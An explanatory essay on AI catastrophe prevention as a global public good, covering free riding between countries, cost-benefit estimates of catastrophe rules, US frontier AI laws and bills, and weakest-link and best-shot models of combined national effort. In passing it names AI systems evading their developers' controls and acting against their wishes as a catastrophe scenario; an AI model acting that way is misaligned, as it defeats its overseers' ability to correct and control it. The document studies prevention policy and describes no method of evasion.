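# AI catastrophe prevention as a global public good, and the objection that one country's rules only move development abroad

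## Public goods, catastrophe rules and who develops frontier AI

AI catastrophe prevention means lowering the chance that artificial intelligence causes very large harm, such as mass death or a loss of human control over AI systems. It involves both technical research and law. A catastrophe rule is a binding requirement on AI developers meant to lower that chance. Such rules apply mostly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. When one country makes a catastrophe rule that works, people in every country become safer, but that country pays most of the cost. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, and they have a well-developed explanation of why countries tend to supply too little of it.

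### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can withhold it from people who did not pay. Street lighting is an example, because a lamp lights the pavement equally well for one pedestrian or ten, including residents who have not paid their taxes. A sandwich has neither property. A subscription television channel is non-rival, since any number of people can watch, but excludable, since the company can cut off those who stop paying.

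A global public good has both properties across borders. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, is one of the clearest examples. A child born today in any country is safe from the disease, whether or not that country's government contributed to the vaccination campaign, and the child's safety does not make other children less safe.

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. It can be harmful, like smoke from a factory, or helpful, like a neighbour's vaccination. AI development produces both kinds. A developer that skips a safety test keeps all the time it saves, while most of the added risk falls on strangers. A government that makes the developer run the test also protects foreigners, who neither vote for it nor pay it tax. This creates a temptation to free ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others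 provide while contributing nothing.

A numerical example shows how free riding can defeat a rule that would leave everyone better off. Suppose two countries of equal size, A and B, each have frontier AI developers. A catastrophe would cost each country $400 billion. A catastrophe rule in either country lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and rules in both lower it by two. Each one-point reduction is worth $4 billion a year to each country on average. The rule costs the country that makes it $6 billion a year in delays, staff and lost sales. The table gives each country's yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with neither country having a rule.

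| | B makes the rule | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes the rule** | A: +2, B: +2 | A: −2, B: +4 |
| **A does nothing** | A: +4, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B makes the rule, A gains $2 billion by making it too and $4 billion by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A loses $2 billion by acting alone and breaks even by doing nothing. Either way, A is $2 billion better off without a rule, and so is B, because the countries are alike. Both therefore end up with zero, although each would have gained $2 billion if both had made the rule. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The $4 billion that B gains when A acts alone is the externality of A's rule, and B is free riding when it takes that gain and does nothing.

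The result depends heavily on the cost. If the rule cost $3 billion, A would gain $1 billion by acting alone and would have reason to make the rule without any promise from B. If it cost $9 billion, it would cost more than the $8 billion the two countries would gain in total, and nobody should want it. Free riding blocks a worthwhile rule only when the cost is between the $4 billion that the rule-maker gains and the $8 billion that the world gains. The fact that prevention is a global public good therefore does not imply that no country will provide it alone.

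The table also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the countries' efforts add up, which is one of several ways they could combine. The second is that A's rule doesn't change the danger from B's developers, which is false if the leakage objection is right.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The policy debate is mostly about three kinds of event. Attackers could use AI to make and release a biological weapon or to carry out a very large cyberattack, or developers could lose control of an AI system that then acts against their wishes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names the same three. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, so catastrophe rules would apply to his own company.

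In his essay, Amodei also argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what people do, rather than being fixed. In his view, it depends on which safeguards developers build against misuse and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he were mistaken, and the risk were the same whatever developers did short of stopping, most catastrophe rules would protect no one, at home or abroad.

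The catastrophe thresholds that legislators are considering are low. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays these details from Politico, which noted that the wording mirrors California's AI laws. An attack that shut down one country's hospitals for a week could pass that threshold and do little harm elsewhere. The case for calling prevention a global public good rests on much larger events that would cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody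 can shut down.

### Three kinds of catastrophe rule

Catastrophe rules vary considerably in how much they burden developers. The least burdensome require a company to disclose how it handles dangerous capabilities and to report incidents, but otherwise let it operate as before.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a rule of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The official digest, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists the main duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it takes account of national and international standards. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from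 models it uses internally. The office must set up a channel for reports of critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the state's Attorney General enforces it with civil penalties. An earlier draft would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the final version dropped this requirement. SB 53 does not give California any power to hold back a model.

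Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Testing or auditing before release burdens developers more. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in Congress in December 2026, would create a full licensing system for advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that a new regulator in the US Commerce Department would have to approve a model before its developer could release it, and that independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. A company under such a law would pay for the tests, face some delay on every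 new model, and risk being refused after it had spent the money on training. A licence for release also leaves a gap, because a company can use a powerful model internally without selling access to it.

The most burdensome kind of rule limits the pace of development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are created within a given jurisdiction. Pacing slows the advance of capabilities without stopping development. It became a mainstream proposal in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it.

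The current example is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the US representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or limit the inputs used to develop them. Those inputs would presumably include compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the processing time on them. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use, which a release licence does not cover, as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the bills before Congress but consider its timetable its biggest problem, because emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

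Anthropic's voluntary delays are the clearest example of what a company gives up by slowing down. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and he recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. Amodei gave a different but compatible explanation, saying that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According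 to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a field where the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic is in the same position as country A in the table, except that its rivals are companies rather than countries. It would accept a long wait if the law bound its rivals too, but it accepts only a much shorter one alone. A national law can solve that problem among companies in the same country, but there is no authority above countries to solve it among them.

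Of the three examples, only SB 53 is in force.

### Who builds frontier AI

In late 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fortune (2026) notes that people sometimes call these companies "frontier labs". Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large general-purpose models in the United States. Nvidia, also American, designs the chips that much of the industry uses.

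China is the only country besides the United States with developers close to the frontier. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leading American ones. Other countries have a smaller presence. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, and the French company Mistral trains large open-weight models that have not caught up with the Chinese ones.

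A two-country table therefore oversimplifies less here than it would for climate change, where dozens of governments control a meaningful share of emissions. A catastrophe rule that binds frontier developers where they work has to come from the United States, one of its states or China. Nearly every other country is in the position B occupies when A acts alone. It gets the protection, gives up little or nothing for it, and has correspondingly little say in whether the protection exists.

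The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

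Trump gave competition with China as a reason for going slowly on AI rules. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on AI because he disliked an early version of its text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", Fortune reported. The order he later signed asked AI companies for voluntary collaboration.

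Many people share the worry behind his remark, including some who take the danger seriously. They fear that a country that restrains its own developers may bear the full burden and see the same systems appear a little later somewhere else. This raises two questions about any country considering catastrophe rules: how much it gains from them when most of the people they protect live abroad, and whether they reduce the danger or only move it elsewhere.

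## How much of the benefit one country keeps

A country's benefit share is the fraction of a rule's worldwide benefit that the country making the rule receives. The share was one half in the two-country table, but it is usually far smaller for real countries. Economists use it to predict how much protection each government will provide.

### Why countries stop too early

Suppose each country decides how strict to make its own catastrophe rule. Let xᵢ stand for country i's effort, X for the total effort of all countries, and B(X) for the benefit which that total brings to the whole world. Country i's benefit share is sᵢ, and Cᵢ(xᵢ) is what its effort costs it. A government that counts only its own citizens wants to make sᵢB(X) − Cᵢ(xᵢ) as large as possible. Taking other countries' efforts as fixed, it tightens the rule until a little more strictness would cost as much as it brings home:

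sᵢ × B′(X) = Cᵢ′(xᵢ)

Here B′(X) is the extra world benefit from one more unit of effort, and Cᵢ′(xᵢ) is the cost of that unit. The best outcome for the world requires a different condition in every country:

B′(X) = Cᵢ′(xᵢ)

The benefit shares add up to one, so B′(X) is the sum of what the extra unit is worth to each country. This is a version of the economist Paul Samuelson's condition that a public good should be provided up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, derived the same pair of results for greenhouse gas emissions. He added that there is strictly one condition per country, rather than Samuelson's single condition, because each country makes its own cuts at its own cost.

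For example, suppose a rule makes developers test every new model before release, and each day of testing is worth $100 billion to the world. The first day costs the country $2 billion, the second $4 billion, the third $6 billion and so on, because longer delays are more disruptive. A country with a 4% benefit share gains $4 billion from each day, so it stops after two days. It acts even if no other country does, but it requires only a twenty-fifth of the 50 days that would be best for the world. The gap would be smaller if the first few days caught most of the danger, because later days would then be worth little to anyone.

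The derivation, like the two-country table, assumes that national efforts add up. Still, governments behave somewhat as it predicts. Chen and Zeckhauser examined countries' pledges for the Paris climate conference and found that larger nations, which keep more of the benefit of their own efforts, promised much more in proportion to their national income.

### What a rule is worth to Americans

To express a share of the benefit in dollars, economists need a value for the lives that a rule saves. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying (Robinson, *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*). If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been using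 about $11.7 million, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). The example below uses $13 million per life, regardless of nationality.

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a rule that lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, would save 8.2 million lives on average, worth about $107 trillion. The United States has about 340 million people, so 340,000 of those lives would be American, worth about $4.4 trillion. That is only about 4% of the total benefit, but it comes to $13,000 per American. If the rule also raised the risk from other countries, that increase would have to be subtracted from the 0.1 points first.

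A country of 50 million people, about as many as Spain or South Korea, keeps 0.6% of the benefit. At the same value per life, the rule is worth $650 billion to it.

A country's share of the benefit depends heavily on how foreign lives are valued, which is a moral choice. If each country's lives are valued in proportion to its income per person, its benefit share equals its share of world output, which is about a quarter for the United States. The rule is still worth $4.4 trillion to Americans, but the world total falls to roughly $18 trillion because most people live in countries with much lower incomes. If the country of 50 million has half the American income per person, its benefit share rises to almost 2% while its dollar benefit falls to $325 billion.

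The table shows whether the rule would pass a cost-benefit test at different total costs. The figure in each heading is the benefit counted in that test.

| Cost of the rule | Country of 50 million, $13m per life ($0.65tn) | United States ($4.4tn) | World, lives valued by income ($18tn) | World, all lives valued equally ($107tn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4tn | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
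| $2tn | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $10tn | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| $50tn | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A country that keeps only a small share of the benefit can therefore still gain from acting alone. If lives in every country are valued equally, the United States gains whenever a rule's worldwide benefit is more than 24 times its cost. For the country of 50 million people, the threshold is 164 times. These ratios are high for most policies, but a cheap and effective rule could meet them because preventing billions of deaths is worth so much.

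California has a small share, with about 39 million people, or half a percent of the world's population, but it still passed SB 53, the light disclosure law described above.

### Two estimates of how much to spend

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies ordinary American cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least five billion people. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for each decade if the risk is constant. On those figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

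Shulman and Thornley then listed measures that the US government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They judged that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

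That is the same reduction as in the example, but they valued it much more cautiously. They assumed that five people in nine would die, so the reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduced it to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

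Their own best guesses are a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life saved and a 3% discount rate. With these figures, the benefit is much larger, at about $8 trillion, or more than 20 times the cost. They concluded that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if only the benefits to its own citizens count.

Shulman and Thornley also described a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. That example depends on their cautious values. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the same reduction is worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans, so the United States would gain even if it paid the full cost.

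The AI part of their programme is research funding of at most $10 billion. It includes no catastrophe rule, so one can infer little from the favourable ratio about a law that delays new models or blocks their release. The method still applies to such a law if the cost of delay replaces the research budget.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones looked at AI alone. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. His model balances consumption today against the chance of surviving to enjoy later years. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most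 half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones ran 10 million simulations with other values, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

These percentages look too high for Jones's own inputs. He puts yearly GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to $134,000 per person. In his baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even removing the full half a percentage point of risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year for a decade. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares a value of life measured in years of income with a share of income given up in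 each of ten years.

The two studies also make very different assumptions about what safety costs. In Jones's baseline, the first 0.1-point reduction in risk costs about $27,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $1,200 per American for the same reduction. In both studies, survival is worth a great deal to the people who pay. Whether a particular measure passes the national test depends mostly on how cheaply it lowers the risk, which neither study measures.

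### The trouble with guessed probabilities

No AI catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so every probability in these calculations is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of their three. They defend the reduction of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit everything known about this one. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000, which they consider a low bar, but they do not calculate the figure. The programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points with their cautious values, and at 0.025 points with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. Someone who expects a reduction of only 0.01 points would therefore reject the programme under either set of values.

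Critics of climate economics have objected to this kind of precision for years. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* argues that pressure to produce solid-looking numbers kept officials from facing how uncertain the numbers were. In January 2026, the EPA gave uncertainty as its reason for no longer estimating the health benefits of cleaner air. Robinson replied that leaving out an uncertain benefit treats it as zero, which is usually the least plausible value. Her example was a fine-particle standard that the agency had estimated would cost $590 million in 2032 and bring more than $22 billion in benefits. The benefits would still exceed the costs if the agency had overstated them by a factor of 30.

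Her reply works less well for AI, because the evidence on particles comes from people who breathed them. But it suggests a more modest use of the numbers, which is to calculate how effective a rule would have to be. At $13 million per life, a rule that costs Americans $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 440,000. People can debate whether a given testing requirement lowers the risk that much without first agreeing on the total risk from AI.

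Another reason for caution is that economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $130,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance, and may not have the money. This matters more for Jones's 1% risk than for a rule that changes the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

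Slowing AI also delays its benefits. In later slides, Jones (2025) asked what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for very fast economic growth. He found that people who are fairly averse to risk should accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even the most cautious group he considered should accept about 25%, because people who avoid an AI catastrophe can still die of other causes, such as cancer. If a rule delayed cures for years, more people would die, and the national test has to include those deaths.

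### Why governments still do little

If a cheap rule benefits a country more than it costs, free riding between countries can't be the main reason the government fails to adopt it. Shulman and Thornley point to problems inside each country. Most people find it hard to grasp how likely or large a global catastrophe might be. Anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, so citizens face the same public-good problem as countries. Politicians also have little to gain, because few voters ask for such measures.

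The way the benefits and costs are distributed makes this worse. The $4.4 trillion benefit in the example is spread over 340 million people, each of whom gets a slightly better chance of staying alive and won't notice it. The cost falls on a handful of AI companies that can measure their delays in weeks and their losses in dollars. If the rule works, voters cannot tell whether it prevented a catastrophe or whether none was coming.

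Some governments may also think that the risk is tiny, that the rule wouldn't lower it, or that rivals would overtake the companies the rule restrains. These governments are disagreeing about the benefit rather than free riding.

Free riding helps explain why governments prefer mild rules to strict ones. A government that counts 4% of the benefit may accept a disclosure law but refuse a limit on the pace of development, even if the limit would do the world much more good. American laws fit this explanation, since the only one of the three examples above in force is a disclosure law. They fit the domestic explanations equally well, because companies also resist disclosure laws less than they resist stricter rules.

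### Benefits to people not yet born

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He described reducing such risks as a global public good that markets will undersupply, because even a large nation captures only a small portion of the value. He added that a single world government might also capture only a small fraction, since most of the people who benefit have not been born. Future people would pay enormous sums for a little more safety now, but they have no way to make the trade.

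By his estimate, this could greatly shrink the benefit share. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) people could still live. Everyone alive today would be less than one millionth of that total. Nordhaus (2015) calls a similar problem in climate policy "temporal free-riding": people today benefit from high emissions, and later generations suffer the harm.

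The argument depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject this assumption. They also object that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could keep. They would instead count what present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley would spend on refuges where survivors could rebuild.

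Counting future generations reduces a country's share of the total benefit, but not the amount its living citizens receive. The rule in the example is worth $4.4 trillion to Americans alive today, whether the number of people born after them is zero or ten million billion.

### Whether to count foreigners

American officials have argued for years about whether to count benefits to foreigners when evaluating a national rule. The dispute concerns the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to decide whether rules on cars or power plants are worth their cost. The estimate can include harm worldwide or only harm to the United States. Kotchen reports an American share of about $4.24 out of a global figure of $40, or 11%. This share is well above the American share of world population because the climate models he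 uses distribute the damage roughly in proportion to national output.

The official US estimate of the social cost of carbon has changed with the presidency. White House economists under Barack Obama set it at $42 a tonne, and the first Trump administration lowered it to less than $5, according to Carbon Brief's *US White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Much of the fall came from counting only domestic harm, but the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that the Trump estimates also included a 7% discount rate, which gives very little weight to harm far in the future. The Biden administration returned to global estimates, and in 2023 the EPA produced figures of $140 to $380 a tonne for emissions in 2030.

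In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the White House regulatory chief, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. He also told them not to put a dollar value on climate harm, because the uncertainties were "too great". In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, using an analysis that left out climate damage. The agency argued that the standards' effect on temperature was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues in response that small effects from many policies add up to large ones. The same argument applies to an AI rule that removes a small part of a large risk.

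Supporters of the domestic figure argue that a government should judge a rule by what it does for the citizens who pay for it, as American agencies have traditionally done. They also doubt that other countries will reciprocate. Supporters of the global figure reply that harm abroad often reaches Americans too, and that American cuts may persuade other countries to make their own. Kotchen's model formalises the second argument. A purely self-interested country can gain by counting the whole world's benefit if other countries respond to its restraint with their own, or if countries face the same choice repeatedly and can punish free riders. If other countries don't respond, it is better off counting only its own benefit.

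Whether to count foreign benefits matters less for cheap AI rules than for climate rules. The domestic carbon figure is so low that many climate rules fail a cost-benefit test unless foreign benefits are included. In the AI example, a rule that costs Americans less than $4.4 trillion passes on domestic benefits alone.

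## Weakest-link, best-shot and other ways national efforts combine

The calculations so far assumed that national efforts add up, so that a unit of effort protects the world equally well wherever it comes from. For many public goods, efforts combine differently. An aggregation rule is the formula that combines countries' separate efforts into the protection they all receive. A different rule can change which countries act and how much they do. Under one rule, free riding disappears, although protection can still fail.

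The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main alternatives to simply adding up contributions in 1983. Sandler (2006) applied them to military alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and showed that the formula used to combine contributions can greatly change which policies make sense.

### Hirshleifer's three rules

Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be the efforts of n countries, and let X be the protection that every country receives. The rule assumed so far is summation:

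X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Cuts in greenhouse gases combine in this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever country emits it.

Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection equals the smallest effort made by any country:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with the story of a low-lying island called Anarchia, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each resident builds a dyke against the sea. Once the water rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so a resident whose dyke is two metres higher gets no extra protection. Disease eradication is a real example, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others.

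Under the best-shot rule, everyone's protection equals the largest effort:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

To illustrate the best-shot case, Hirshleifer imagined several anti-missile batteries around a city, firing at one incoming nuclear missile. A single hit saves the city, and a second adds nothing. The economists Caparrós and Finus give other examples in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, including protection against asteroids and the search for a cure for Ebola. Once one country has found a cure, the others don't need to find it again.

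If three countries make efforts of 2, 3 and 5, the world gets 10 units of protection under summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

### Three identical countries

Suppose three identical countries each gain 3 from every unit of protection, so a unit is worth 9 to the world. Each country can supply up to ten units, at a constant cost per unit. The table shows what happens if each country considers only its own gain.

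| | A unit of effort costs 2 | A unit of effort costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Summation** | All three countries act | No country acts, although a unit that costs 5 is worth 9 to the world |
| **Weakest-link** | The countries match one another, at any level from zero to ten | No country acts, and none should, because one more unit of protection costs the world 15 |
| **Best-shot** | One country acts and two ride free | No country acts, although a unit that costs 5 is worth 9 to the world |

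Suppose the weakest-link rule applies, each level costs 2, and all three countries are at level four. A country that moves up to five pays 2 more and gains nothing, because the minimum is still four. A country that drops to three saves 2 but loses 3, because its own protection falls too. Level four is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no country can gain by changing its choice alone. The same is true of every other level the countries share. All three would prefer level ten, where each has a net gain of 10, but they can also get stuck at zero.

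Raising the common level by one unit costs each country 2 and gives it a benefit of 3, so the world's total cost is 6 and its total benefit is 9. The joint test multiplies both sides of the private test by three, so the two tests always have the same result when countries are identical. The gap between the tests that allowed free riding in the earlier two-country table is therefore absent here.

No country can free ride on a weakest-link good, because a country that provides nothing gets nothing. The difficulty is coordination, since one laggard can ruin everyone's protection. Suppose that each of three countries is deciding whether to supply its first unit. A country that acts gives up 2 for certain and gains 3 only if both of the others act, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above two thirds. If the other two decide independently, each has to be at least 82% likely to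 act. With ten countries, each of the other nine would have to be about 96% likely to act.

The best-shot rule creates free riding. At a cost of 5 per unit, no country acts, because it would pay 5 for a benefit of 3, and the world misses a net gain of 4 per unit. At a cost of 2, a country gains 1 per unit by acting if nobody else will, while the other two each gain 3 for doing nothing. A second country that also acted would pay 2 for no benefit. Each country would therefore prefer that another one act, and the rule doesn't determine which one has to. If they can't agree, there is an equilibrium in which each acts with a probability of 18% and nobody acts 54% of the time.

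If contributions are added together and the cost is the same, all three countries contribute out of self-interest. Based on results like these, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

The private and joint tests match only if countries know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a weakest-link good for which each participant knows only its own cost. Even the best equilibrium was inefficient, although the participants were alike before they learned their costs. A country with low costs can't be sure that the others will match its effort, so some of that effort may be wasted.

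### Weaker-link and better-shot goods

Many public goods fall between the weakest-link and best-shot extremes. A good is weaker-link if the smallest efforts matter most but larger ones still help, and better-shot if the largest efforts matter most but smaller ones still help. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes both kinds as common in problems that cross borders, and its examples include atmospheric monitoring.

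Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described one way to build cases between summation and the weakest-link rule. He ranked the efforts from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Under summation every weight is one, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest effort has any weight. In the intermediate cases, the weights decline from the smallest effort to the largest.

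Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used a single formula that covers the whole range from weakest-link to best-shot. For three countries with equal weights, it can take this form:

X = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ) / 3]^(1/r)

If r is 1, protection is the average effort, which works like summation on a smaller scale. Values of r below 1 give weaker-link goods, and protection approaches the lowest country's effort as r becomes more negative. Values above 1 give better-shot goods, and protection approaches the highest country's effort as r grows. The table shows what one more unit of effort achieves when the three countries start at 1, 4 and 4.

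| Value of r | Protection at the start | Increase if the lowest effort rises from 1 to 2 | Increase if one of the others rises from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weaker-link) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 1 (average) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (better-shot) | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Helping the laggard is worth about 14 times as much as more effort by a leader when r is −1, but when r is 2, an extra unit of effort by a leader is worth almost three times as much as one by the laggard.

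Cornes and Hartley proved that weaker-link goods normally have just one equilibrium, whereas the strict weakest-link rule allows many. They also found that as the good approaches strict weakest-link, identical countries generally end up below the level of protection that is best for all of them. In one of their examples, each country divides a budget of 12 between its own consumption and protection, and cares equally about the two. The best common level of protection is 6, but three countries would settle at 3 each, and eleven countries at 1 each.

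The claim that weakest-link goods escape free riding is safe only when no country's effort can make up for any of another's shortfall. Suppose instead that it can make up for even a little, and that eleven countries are at the same level. If one of them makes a very small extra effort, protection rises by only an eleventh of that effort, but that country pays the full cost. Each country therefore does better to cut its effort slightly and let the others make up most of the difference.

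Better-shot goods usually have several equilibria. In the cases Cornes and Hartley solved, when a good is close enough to best-shot, one country contributes and the rest do nothing, as with a pure best-shot good.

### When countries value protection differently

In the three-country example, suppose A and B still gain 3 from each unit but C gains only 1, perhaps because its government thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Each unit costs 2, so C would lose 1 on every unit it supplied and therefore supplies none. Under the weakest-link rule, A and B then get no protection either, however much they spend.

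One more unit of protection now passes the joint test, since it costs the three countries 6 and brings them 7, but it fails the private test for C, which would bear a loss to provide it. C doesn't want the good enough to pay for its part. It isn't free riding, because it gets nothing from the others.

This gives A and B a reason to pay C. If each of them gives C 0.6 for every unit, C comes out 0.2 ahead and A and B gain 0.4 each. They could also supply staff or technology that brings C's cost below 1. Under the weakest-link rule, unlike under summation, A and B cannot make up for C by doing more themselves.

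Hirshleifer's 1985 note shows the general pattern for two parties whose costs rise with effort. Each party matches the other up to the level it would choose for itself and then stops, so the less willing party sets the level for both. The most efficient level lies between the two parties' preferred levels. Moving towards it helps the more willing party at the other's expense, so agreement usually requires a payment.

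Brooks objected that the dyke story doesn't fit the formula. On a square island divided between two people, each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square. A resident who also builds a dyke along the boundary, which is one side long, is fully enclosed and no longer depends on the neighbour. This costs half as much again, but it may be worth the money for somebody with a careless neighbour. The strict rule therefore applies only where nobody can buy separate protection, which is more plausible for a disease that spreads between people than for a flood.

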